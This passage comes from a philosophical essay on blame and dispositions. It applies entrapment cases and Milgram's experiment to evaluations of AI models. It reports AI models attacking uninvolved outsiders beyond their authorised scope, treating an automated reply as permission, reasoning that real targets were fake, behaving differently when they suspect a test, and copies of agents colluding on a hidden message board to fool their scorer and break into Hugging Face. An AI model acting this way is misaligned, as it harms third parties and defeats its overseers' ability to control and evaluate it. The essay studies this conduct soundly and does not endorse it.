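1. she thinks the situation is real, or may well be;
2. the temptation is of a kind and size she could meet without the testers;
3. she acts on a motive she already had, not one that the testers gave her; and
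4. the testers accept a refusal.

The fourth condition matters more than it might seem. If a person has a probability *p* of giving in each time someone asks, and each occasion is independent, the probability that she gives in at least once in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

If someone has a 10% chance of agreeing to each request, and the requests are independent, she has about an 88% chance of agreeing to at least one of 20. A persistent tester can therefore get nearly anyone with a slight weakness to fail eventually, and the failure alone won't distinguish that person from someone who would have agreed at once. Real requests are rarely independent, though, because persistence may wear people down or put them on their guard.

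Greylord does fairly well by these standards, since the agents offered the kind of bribe they already believed corrupt lawyers were paying in the same courts. Looseley's case also does well. Jacobson's case fails the standard on persistence, and probably the one on motive, because the letters gave him a political reason to buy.

Milgram's experiment is a mixed case. Some subjects doubted that it was real, and the experimenter treated the first three refusals as hesitation. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of social psychology, cites Nestar Russell's historical work, which suggests that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high rates of obedience. That would make the 65% figure a poor estimate of how often people obey cruel orders in general. But it wouldn't show that the experiment created the obedience, because the men already had a habit of deferring to experts, and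 Milgram found an arrangement in which that habit would take them to 450 volts. Their willingness to go so far may still have developed during the experiment, as they pressed one switch after another. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) mentions a similar explanation, that people tend to continue what they have started. If a man would have refused to begin at 450 volts, he did not arrive simply disposed to give a stranger that shock.

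### The ethics of tempting people

Testing people in this way can harm them even when nobody prosecutes. One observer watched a confident businessman become "a twitching, stuttering wreck" within 20 minutes of entering Milgram's laboratory. In 1964 the psychologist Diana Baumrind objected that Milgram had caused his subjects severe distress without adequately protecting them. Milgram replied that 84% of those who answered his survey were glad to have taken part. That is some reassurance, but none of them had agreed beforehand to find out whether they would torture a man.

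In *Entrapment, Temptation and Virtue Testing* (2022), Hill, McLeod and Tanyi think that, other things being equal, entrapping someone is worse than merely tempting her on purpose, which is worse than merely testing her virtue. An employer who leaves cash on a desk to test a new cleaner's honesty may hope she leaves it there, whereas an officer trying to entrap her needs her to take it.

Even a well-meant test exposes people to a danger they might never have met. In *R v Mack* (1988), the Supreme Court of Canada condemned "random virtue-testing" by the police partly because it may draw in people who would otherwise have had nothing to do with crime. A handbag left as bait is easier to justify in a station where thieves are active than in a quiet park, because a person who takes it in the station is more likely to be a thief already.

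The counterfactual view has trouble fully explaining this objection. If Judge Counterfactual is already as blameworthy as a judge who takes bribes, a tester who sends her a briber may cause her to lose her job and her freedom, but he doesn't add to her guilt. Most people would think he had also harmed her morally, by leading her into a wrong she would otherwise never have committed. They can be right only if taking the bribe makes her more blameworthy than being someone who would take it.

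## What tests of AI models show about their dispositions

Beach imagined rewinding a choice and replaying it to see whether the agent would choose differently. Researchers can more or less do this with AI language models, which are programs that write text and can operate other software. What a model does depends on the text it receives and on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that its makers set by training it. Running a model doesn't normally change its weights, so testers can give it the same text a thousand times, and it carries nothing over from one run to the next. Psychologists couldn't send one of Milgram's subjects back to the start of his session, with no memory of it, to see whether he would obey again, so they had to compare groups of similar people.

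### Rates and rare events

Testers call a model's tendency to behave in a certain way a *propensity*, as distinct from its capability to do so. To measure one, they write a scenario in which the model has a task and an opportunity to do something unwanted. They run the scenario many times, because the model picks its words partly at random and may act differently each time. The share of runs in which it does the unwanted thing estimates its chance of doing so in that scenario, whereas Zimmerman could only suppose that Georg had a 99% chance of shooting.

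Tests can easily miss rare misconduct. The formula for a person who faces repeated requests also gives the chance of catching a model at least once. If a model misbehaves in 1 run in 1,000, testers have only about a 10% chance of catching it in 100 independent runs, and they need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. If people then use the model a million times in similar circumstances, they should expect about 1,000 cases of misconduct.

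A clean test record is weaker evidence of good behavior than it seems. If a model shows no misconduct in 500 runs, its true rate of misconduct could still be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence, which would mean about 6,000 cases in a million uses. This estimate assumes that real use resembles the test. A model that misbehaves only after failing at a task for hours, for example, will seldom do so when people ask it for simple things such as recipes.

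A rate of misbehavior can also combine two properties of a disposition. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish a disposition's *strength*, how likely it is to show itself under the right conditions, from its *robustness*, how wide a range of conditions will bring it out. A dog that always sits for its master but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition that is not robust. If a model misbehaves in 29% of runs spread evenly over 100 scenarios, it may do so every time in 29 of them and never in the rest, or about 29% of the time in each.

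### Astra, Sol and the limits of an exercise

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). It reports a test of whether three OpenAI models would attack uninvolved outsiders to finish simulated security exercises. The models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newest of the three, GPT-6 Astra. In each exercise, the model had to break into a practice target, and its instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack. The internet seemed reachable but wasn't on the list. The model usually started with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed. Other AI models made up the response to every command, so no real outsider was at risk.

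Souly and colleagues ran each of 100 scenarios five times with OpenAI's safeguards against such attacks switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on outsiders in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. GPT-5.5 completed none, though it faced a smaller set of scenarios. Some runs ended with the model still stuck at an early stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

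Souly and colleagues then took the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most often in early testing and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs without the sentence and in 4 of 49 with it, so much of its tendency to attack was apparently a tendency to exploit an unclear rule. In the same ten scenarios, it asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. An automatic reply told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting in its written reasoning that the message was probably automated.

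OpenAI reports that, across its own tests, Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. That finding and these figures could both be correct, since the two organisations used different scenarios. Hartshorne and May's schoolchildren also behaved differently from one test to another. These figures therefore don't establish that Astra is generally worse than Sol.

### Replaying a real incident

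UK AISI designed its simulation after models had attacked real people during a security exercise. It ran the exercise 122 times in July 2026 with several models, and in 10 runs a model took unsanctioned action against people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant harmful code in a stranger's software, and described the stranger as an invented part of the exercise.

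In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the moment just before that attack. Long tasks require a model to summarise its progress from time to time, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the stranger was real and uninvolved. They then let the model continue in a simulation, and in separate runs they stopped and asked it whether an attack would hurt anyone. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. Yet even after 16 edits, it went on with the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

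Psychologists cannot similarly change one fact in a person's memory and replay the decision. The result is also a reason not to rely on a model's answers about what it would do. Milgram's students poorly predicted what other people would do, whereas Mythos 5 gave the right answer about the act and then did it anyway.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through the 100 simulated scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider, and the share in which it stated in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

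| Model | Maker | Tried to deliver harmful code | Stated that responses were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | under 10% |

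A low attack rate doesn't always reflect restraint, since a model may be willing to attack but see no practical way to do it. When Opus 5 held back, the main reason in its reasoning was that an attack would be harmful or against the rules. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles.

### Models that suspect a test

Astra's 89% makes it very hard to know what the model would do to real people. Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of suspicion, which distort the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in reality, so the test overestimates its misconduct. A model that suspects someone is testing whether it behaves well may behave better than usual, so the test underestimates its misconduct.

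The first problem may make Astra's rate in the table too high. The second affects the newer Anthropic models. Their rates are very low, but they suspected a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether Anthropic's training made the newer models better behaved or better at recognising tests.

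Testers can look for these suspicions in the reasoning that models write out before they act, but this reasoning is only a rough guide. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) explains that a model may mention that it could be in a test and later reason confidently as if the situation were real. The reasoning may also be an excuse. Astra once claimed that a string of characters was one character too short and cited this as evidence of a simulation, but the string had the correct length. Mythos 5 often inferred that the stranger was artificial because his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers also keep such files. All the faulty arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues identified supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, though they admit that their evidence about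 its cause is indirect.

Only some models respond differently when told that their plans are real. *VirtualCrime* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers questioned models about plans for simulated crimes. When the researchers claimed that a user was carrying out the plans in the real world, and added a claim about the model's responsibility, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused in 73.2% of runs, up from 4.5%. The six models from other companies never refused, however the situation was described. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, rated the claim credible in up to 96.4% of runs but still gave much the same answers. So even if a model believes a situation is simulated, that belief may not explain what it does there.

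In some runs, Astra described the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and attacked it anyway. Some of Milgram's subjects had similar doubts, and someone who is unsure whether his victim is real can still be reckless. It is harder to draw conclusions from runs in which Astra consistently treated the target as fake.

### Whether contrived scenarios reveal anything

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that a model's makers didn't intend, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They think the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to their animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and they urge AI researchers to avoid the same mistakes. They work in the field themselves, at the UK AI Security Institute.

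The tests of Astra and Mythos 5, which came after Summerfield and colleagues wrote, avoid some of these faults. Counting attacks over 500 runs is better than describing one run, and adding a single sentence to the instructions is a proper experiment. The finding that Astra attacked outsiders in 29% of runs also does not depend on its having secret goals. Järviniemi and colleagues' use of the term "motivated reasoning" is harder to justify, because it normally describes a person who wants something to be true.

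Testers may also be able to get almost any behaviour from a model if they keep adjusting the scenario. Souly and colleagues generated their scenarios with a prompt that included guidance on which situations were likely to produce the unwanted behaviour. Russell's criticism of Milgram's procedure applies here too, so 29% is a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary work. But this doesn't show that the scenarios created the tendency. The instructions never suggested an attack on outsiders, and the July incident had already shown that models could meet such an opportunity by accident and take it. The incident is perhaps the best evidence that the tendency wasn't just a product of the test design, though it is less direct evidence about Astra, which wasn't among the models that UK AISI named in it.

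The opposite risk is that a scenario isn't tempting enough. UK AISI notes that a sophisticated model might sabotage its users' work only when it is confident of success, so ordinary tests would miss it, just as a sting would miss a corrupt judge who can recognise an undercover agent.

### A mathematical model of propensity

The complaint about weak theory is harder to meet, because a rate of misconduct in one set of scenarios isn't yet a measure of a trait. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, try to supply a measure by adapting the mathematics of school examinations. Examiners often treat ability as a hidden number *θ* and the difficulty of a question as a number *b* on the same scale. The probability of a right answer is

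*P* = *σ*(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

The probability always rises with ability, and it is one half when ability equals difficulty. The number *a* determines how sharply it rises around that point.

More of a propensity doesn't always help. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A model that is too cautious will take the $10, and one that is too reckless will try for the $500. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question an *ideal band* with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and multiply two curves together:

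*P* = *A* × *σ*(*a*′(*θ* − *l*)) × *σ*(*a*′(*u* − *θ*)).

Here *θ* is the strength of the propensity and *r* is half the width of the band. The term *a*′ = *a* + *e*^(1/*r*) − 1 makes the curve steeper when the band is narrow, and the factor *A* = 1/*σ*(*a*′*r*)² makes success certain in the middle of the band.

In the example, caution is the propensity and the band runs from −3 to 1. If *a* is 1, a model with a caution of −1 is certain to choose well. At a caution of 1, on the edge of the band, its chance is about 54%, and at 3 it is about 4%. If a model cannot have too much of a quality, the upper limit becomes infinite and the formula reduces to the examiners' formula. To measure a model, researchers give it many questions with known bands and find the *θ* that makes its answers most likely.

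Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the method on six families of models, using multiple-choice questions about four propensities: risk aversion, a preference for red over blue, extraversion, and a readiness to answer questions about things one doesn't know. Another AI model estimated the bands from written rules. The propensities measured on one set of questions predicted behaviour on new questions, and the predictions improved when the researchers also took capabilities into account.

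This is some evidence that models have tendencies that extend beyond a single scenario, which is more than situationists would expect of people. But the questions were deliberately easy, and the researchers had pushed the models' propensities in one direction or the other before measuring them. A readiness to attack strangers after hours of failure may be much less consistent. The band also describes what a task requires, so a propensity outside it may be a fault without being a moral fault.

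### What a record of behaviour leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour may not determine what it would do in a new situation. They assume, in the predictor's favour, that the agent has a model of cause and effect, is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it, and always does what it expects to work best. They call the agent *weakly predictable* in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one.

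Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to do well. Of the patients it has seen, 40% had good blood pressure. In that group, A always worked and B worked half the time. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. Nobody has observed how either treatment works on people whose pressure would have been poor without the drug, so the AI could hold different beliefs about them, even though its record seems to favour A. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit every past observation. In the first, A would work for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%. In the second, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. An observer therefore can't tell from the record which treatment the AI will choose.

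Their first theorem states exactly when an observer can rule a decision out. In a simple case like this one, where treatment either works or fails and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the observer can rule out B only if

*P*(good pressure and success with A) + *P*(good pressure and failure with B) > 1.

The two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2, so the condition fails. The corresponding sum for ruling out A is only 0.2. Since neither treatment affects blood pressure here, no such sum can exceed 1 unless more than half of the observed cases already had good blood pressure. The new situation therefore has to be one the agent often met before.

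Similarly, the indifferent judge and the brittle judge may both have decided every case fairly for twenty years, and we can't tell from their records which of them cares about justice. Testers can avoid the limit set by the theorem by putting an agent in the new situation instead of predicting its behaviour from the old one. But this works only if the agent treats the test as it would treat the real situation, and a model that recognises the test may not.

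### What has the disposition

When Astra attacks outsiders in one run and not in another, it isn't obvious whether the tendency belongs to the weights, to the weights together with the model's instructions, or to the character it plays in a given conversation.

The weights clearly matter, because eight models faced similar exercises and their rates ranged from 0% to 60%. UK AISI also found that every model it tested for cheating in security exercises tried to cheat, at rates from 7.8% to 14.1%. According to The Decoder, UK AISI thinks these rates depend heavily on the details of a model's training, while more capable models did not clearly cheat more. But the instructions matter too, since adding one sentence to them cut Astra's attacks from about half of the runs to fewer than a tenth with no change to the weights.

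These findings are compatible if the dispositions depend on different conditions. Astra's weights have a tendency to produce attacks when the instructions leave room for them. Astra with the extra sentence has a much weaker tendency to attack. The sentence may prevent the tendency from showing without removing it, like the clerk who sits in on the corrupt judge's meetings. Or it may be closer to good management, as when an employee who took liberties under a vague rule respects a clear one.

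What we should attribute a disposition to depends partly on why we are attributing it. Kasirzadeh and McGeer give two reasons for attributing dispositions. One is that people want to know how a thing will behave when they deal with it. For this purpose, the relevant object is the model with the instructions and safeguards it has in use. The other is to explain behaviour by some lasting structure, as the molecular structure of a vase explains its fragility. The weights are the obvious candidate for this structure because they stay the same from one run to the next.

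The character is the least stable of the three. In UK AISI's case study, testers told a version of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 that it was "Claude Internal", an assistant working inside the company. If a model plays a murderer in a story, the cruelty belongs to the story, just as an actor doesn't become cruel by playing Macbeth. A helpful assistant might be a role in the same sense. That might partly explain why Mythos 5 gave a decent answer when questioned but acted quite differently in the middle of a task. Järviniemi and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that its training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. On either explanation, it would be wrong to infer a settled character from the answers alone. But if a model's role leads it to attack a real person, the victim is still harmed, even if the model was only playing a part.

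How to interpret the repeated runs also depends on what has the disposition. If it belongs to the model's weights, 500 runs are 500 trials of one thing. If each run is a separate agent, the runs are more like 500 identical twins, some of whom attacked while others didn't, and they may have differed only because of random word choices.

### Acts inside a simulation

A judge who takes the FBI's money in a sting has really taken a bribe. It is less clear what Astra did in UK AISI's simulation, where there was no outsider and no software to damage. But breaking its instructions about the limits of the exercise was an actual act, because those instructions were real. Souly and colleagues point out that it broke them whether or not its surroundings were simulated. This is clearest in the four runs where the instructions expressly excluded everything not on the list.

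The attack is harder to classify. The nearest legal case is Shivpuri's, in which a false belief about the drugs was enough for an attempt. If Astra took its target to be a real person, and if a model can have beliefs and intentions of the relevant kind, the run contains something like an attempt. If it took the target to be invented, the run is more like a violent move in a video game. Such a move isn't an attack on anyone, though it may still be evidence of how the player would treat real people.

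The same output can be a wrong in itself or only evidence of how the model would act in other situations, depending on what the model believed. Testers have to infer that belief from the model's reasoning, which may be an excuse. In the July incident, however, Mythos 5 targeted a real stranger, so it did something to him, whether or not a model can be to blame for it.

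## Whether an AI system can be blamed for its dispositions

The stranger whose software Mythos 5 tried to corrupt had good reason to complain, either to Anthropic, which had trained the model, or to UK AISI, which was running it. It is less obvious that he could sensibly have blamed the model itself. If he couldn't blame it for something it did, it is hard to see how anyone could blame a model for what it is only disposed to do.

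### What blaming a machine could achieve

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that people have some reason to blame AI systems, whether or not the systems deserve it. They consider only systems that are agents in a minimal sense taken from the philosopher Christian List. Such a system represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. They think many existing systems qualify. Toddlers and many animals qualify too, so being an agent in this sense doesn't settle whether something can be blameworthy.

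Their argument has two premises:

1. Blaming people has several valuable functions.
2. If blaming some other kind of thing would still serve enough of those functions, there is some reason to blame it.

They set aside retribution as a reason to blame machines, and doubt that it is valuable anyway. Retribution requires blame to harm its target, for example by causing pain or frustrating a desire, and blame probably doesn't harm a machine. But they think blame can still serve other purposes. It could change a system's behaviour if the system learned from criticism or if programmers altered it after complaints. They also imagine a self-driving car that puts getting its passengers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians. Pedestrians can protest against those priorities even if the car understands nothing, just as people still protest against what slaveholders did. Through such protest, pedestrians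 also discuss with one another how cars ought to drive and show which standards they hold. Finally, blame helps people manage their relationships. If a system that draws up staff plans starts neglecting them to hunt for bargains, its owners can stop relying on it, much as an employer might take the job away from a careless butler.

Some of this is hardly blame, since people also stop relying on a faulty thermostat. That is only the grading that Smart called dispraise. Protest is a better candidate for blame, but the comparison with slaveholders is imperfect. Slaveholders who are now dead could have understood the protest when they were alive. If the car could never understand it, the protest seems to be aimed at the company that chose the car's priorities.

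Altehenger and Menges accept that blame is fully appropriate only if its target is blameworthy, and they leave open whether an AI system could be. They argue that the usual moral objection to blaming the innocent is that it harms them, and that this objection doesn't apply if blame can't harm a machine. But if blame is partly a judgement that its target deserves it, then blaming an AI system that doesn't deserve it is a mistake even if it does no harm.

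The argument also extends easily to dispositions. If a test revealed the car's priorities before it had hit anyone, pedestrians could already protest, state their standards and refuse to ride in it. Blaming the car for its disposition would then be about as useful as blaming it for an accident. This suggests that the argument is about when blame is useful, since its conclusion is the same whether or not the car has done anything to deserve blame.

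### Experience and understanding

One argument against blaming AI systems is that they can't be held accountable. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) describe accountability in *No One to Blame* as a relationship in which someone has to explain her conduct to others, who can question her and impose consequences. They argue that AI systems can't fill that role because nobody can sue or imprison them or make them feel remorse. A court could order someone to delete a model, but it is unclear whether the model would lose anything it cared about.

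This is a strong objection to holding AI systems accountable in Watson's sense, but attributability requires less. An AI system that felt nothing might still be to blame in that weaker sense if its conduct expressed its values.

Whether an AI system can be blamed for its dispositions depends on what it understands. Mythos 5 could write that its attack would hurt a real person and then continue the attack. This would be damning in a human, but a model that does it might have understood the harm and given it no weight, or might have learned to produce correct sentences about harm without understanding why harm matters. Philosophers disagree similarly about psychopaths, some of whom can say which acts are wrong but seem not to see why that should stop them. List sees no reason in principle why an electronic system couldn't meet the conditions for moral responsibility. He may be right, but this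 doesn't show that any current system meets them, and a test that records only what a model writes and does can't easily establish whether it does.

### How people divide the blame

Another objection is that blaming a machine shields the people behind it. Nguyen and colleagues draw on research suggesting that presenting AI as independent of human influence protects some organisations from the consequences of its mistakes. They also discuss an agent that attacked a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a freely available program for automating long tasks, and used an invented human identity. Nobody could identify its operator, so the agent was the only party anyone could name.

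Altehenger and Menges accept that this is a real danger and offer three replies. A reason to blame a system can be outweighed, so sometimes people should blame only the designer. In other cases no human is to blame, so nobody escapes blame. And sometimes a victim needs an immediate show of support when the real culprit isn't available. These replies work for single incidents, but they do less to answer the worry about a company with a lasting interest in encouraging people to blame its product.

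Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five studies, reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, in which people in Britain and the United States read about an AI system and a person who contributed in different ways to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated how much each was to blame on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings for five versions of the story.

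| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person told the AI to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The person asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 73 | 49 |
| The AI told the person to hack the accounts | 57 | 87 |
| The AI asked for money and the person chose hacking | 26 | 94 |

People were willing to blame an AI, especially when it had chosen the crime, but they blamed it less than a human in the same position. A person who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders received 87 points of blame, whereas an AI that did so on a person's orders received 47. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought the AI was less free to refuse.

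Another study added the company that had developed the AI. Participants still blamed the AI about as much as before and gave the developer a large share in causing the harm, but they blamed the user less. Splitting the AI into two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, had a similar effect. When the AI had chosen to hack, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. So blaming an AI doesn't automatically clear its developer, but people may blame a user less when there are more candidates for blame. The studies don't test the shielding objection directly, because they didn't compare how people judge a developer with and without an AI to blame.

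### The warning against inner character

The way a story is told can also affect legal judgments. In *Miller v Jackson* (1977), an English case about a cricket club whose balls kept landing in neighbouring gardens, one judge described the balls as falling "like thunderbolts from the heavens". Such language draws attention away from the batsman, even though nobody thinks a cricket ball has a will of its own. Some legal scholars think people make a similar mistake when they say an AI system "decided" to do something. They apply the situationist criticism of character to machines. A system's conduct depends on its training data, its task and the inputs it receives, and people choose most of these. Explaining the conduct by the system's character hides those choices.

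In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Experts objected that this overestimated what the robots could do. In a 2020 resolution, the Parliament said instead that AI activities are nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with a system.

The warning is useful to courts, because a company may describe its product as autonomous to avoid liability. But it doesn't show that AI systems lack dispositions, and UK AISI's comparison of eight models suggests that they have them. A disposition can also be real even if someone else produced it. A guard dog trained to be aggressive is still aggressive. People don't choose their genes or early upbringing either, so if an outside cause ruled out blame, hardly anyone could be blamed for anything. But a model's maker deliberately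 shaped its tendencies and can keep changing them, which is a reason to consider the maker's blame first.

### Formal definitions of blame

Computer scientists have tried to define blame precisely enough to apply it to machines. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a measure in 2018 that compares what an agent did with what it could have done instead. Let *a* be the act it performed and *b* an alternative. The first step is to ask how much *a* raised the probability of a bad outcome:

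*δ* = max(0, *P*(outcome if *a*) − *P*(outcome if *b*)).

The probabilities are those that the agent had, or should have had, before acting. The next step reduces the result if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

*B* = *δ* × (*N* − max(0, *c*(*b*) − *c*(*a*))) / *N*.

Here *c* is the cost of an act, and *N* is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger *N* is, the less cost excuses the agent. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for the outcome is the highest value of *B* among the available alternatives.

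Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's computers to finish its task, and this has an 80% chance of exposing private data. Reporting that it couldn't do the task would have lowered the chance to 10%, but failure would have cost the agent 20 units more. With *N* at 100, this alternative gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A more limited break-in would have had a 40% chance of exposing the data at no extra cost, which gives 0.4. The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the larger of the two values, 0.56.

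The formula doesn't depend on whether the data actually leaked, so it excludes luck in results. It doesn't exclude luck in circumstances, because *a* must be an act the agent performed. If a second agent would have broken in but never found a way to, we can calculate that its break-in *would* have scored 0.56, but the agent scores zero because it actually worked harmlessly on its task.

Sander Beckers, in "Moral Responsibility for AI Systems" (2023), proposes a stricter definition. An agent is responsible for an outcome only if its act caused the outcome and, given what the agent believed, some other act was less likely to cause it. An agent whose break-in exposed nothing would not be responsible for a leak, since there was none. So luck in results affects what an agent is responsible for under Beckers's definition, but doesn't affect the degree of blame under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's.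 Zimmerman could accept both definitions because he distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. Neither supports his view of the emigrant in Argentina, though, because each starts from something the agent did.

### The agents that didn't attack

An incident at OpenAI came close to producing many cases like that of Thomson's two judges. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in an exercise separate from UK AISI's. Each agent was a separately running copy of one of several models, and each had to break into a practice program using one specified flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what happened next. The three were working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

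Perhaps 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible, and agents given one tended to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software, and about 1,200 used it as a message board. They worked together on ways to fool the program that would score them. On 11 July this led about 700 of them to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

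Most of the agents on the board were copies of the same model. About 95% of the attackers ran an unreleased research model, which OpenAI called its "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. A search for agents that had used the board found 1,074 copies of the research model and 122 of Sol. If these figures are roughly right, about 400 of the 500 or so agents that used the board without attacking were also copies of the research model.

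Few of those 500 seem to have stayed out on principle. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon joined in, so at most about 50 of the agents that stayed out came from that group. Many of the others may have finished before the attack started or looked at the board only briefly. Some agents also had tasks they could solve honestly, which gave them less reason to look for the board.

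If the attackers were to blame, the comparative control principle implies that most of the other copies were equally to blame, because they differed mainly in when OpenAI launched them and which tasks it gave them. Their case is clearer than the emigrant's, because these agents had identical weights, whereas nobody can be sure that the emigrant shared the collaborator's character. Someone who accepts the counterfactual view should therefore blame copies that spent the week working on soluble problems. If the copies of Sol that were helping people with recipes would have joined the attack in the same circumstances, she should blame them too, which is very hard to believe.

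One way to avoid the problem is to treat the model, rather than each copy, as the agent. A single agent would then have attacked Hugging Face in some runs and not in others, and the harmless runs would no more reduce its guilt than nights at home reduce a burglar's. But the runs were more separate than one person's evenings. They had different information, wrote out their own reasoning, and even argued with one another. One agent concluded that the activity was malicious and decided not to take part. If it ran the same model as the attackers, blaming the model would mean blaming that agent for an attack it refused to join.

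It makes more sense to attribute the tendency to the weights and to judge each run, if anything can be judged, by what it did. Luck would still greatly affect that judgement. One agent did the most to organise the cheating, and for a time it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. It had the same impossible task as the agent that set up the board but a much larger budget, so it could keep working for longer.

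The agents' written reasoning contains some of what blame would require. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would be useful to the group and they were inclined to help their "peers". One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The evidence also calls for caution because the transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents running Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of them.

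Nobody knows whether the agents would have done something worse if it had served their purpose, and the investigation did not cover that question. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry would require running the models again and reproducing the behaviour in similar situations. The investigators couldn't do this with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and encrypted its weights.

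### Decisions based on disposition

Deactivating the model affected every copy, including those that had done nothing wrong. This would be unjust as a punishment if the copies were separate agents that could deserve anything, but it is easy to defend as a precaution, because the same weights would probably behave the same way again. Unlike executing the rebellious son, storing a model in encrypted form probably harms nobody if the model has no experiences, and OpenAI could reverse it.

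In September 2026, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its given limits in internal tests. This decision also looks like a precaution. OpenAI could reasonably make it without deciding whether the model deserved blame, and would have no reason to hold the model back once it had fixed the problem.

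For the most advanced AI models, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, treats a model's propensities, or dispositions, as possible sources of serious risk, alongside its capabilities. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The propensities it lists include tendencies to deceive people, seek power and collude with other AI systems, as well as "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. Companies that sign the code agree to assess these risks and, if they are unacceptable, to take measures such as restricting or withholding the model.

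Lawlessness would be a vice in a human being, but the code doesn't condemn models for it. The code lists it alongside unreliable performance and a tendency to make up facts, which are faults but not moral ones. It places all the duties on the company, so it treats a model's propensity as a hazard, and only the company can fail to do what it agreed to.

Product liability works differently because it begins after someone has been hurt. Under the EU's 2024 directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If a model is disposed to attack strangers but never has, nobody has a claim. Liability is also a poor guide to blame, because a claimant doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A company may have to pay for a defect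 it could hardly have prevented, however careful it was, and it owes nothing for recklessness that happens to cause no damage.

### When a developer is to blame

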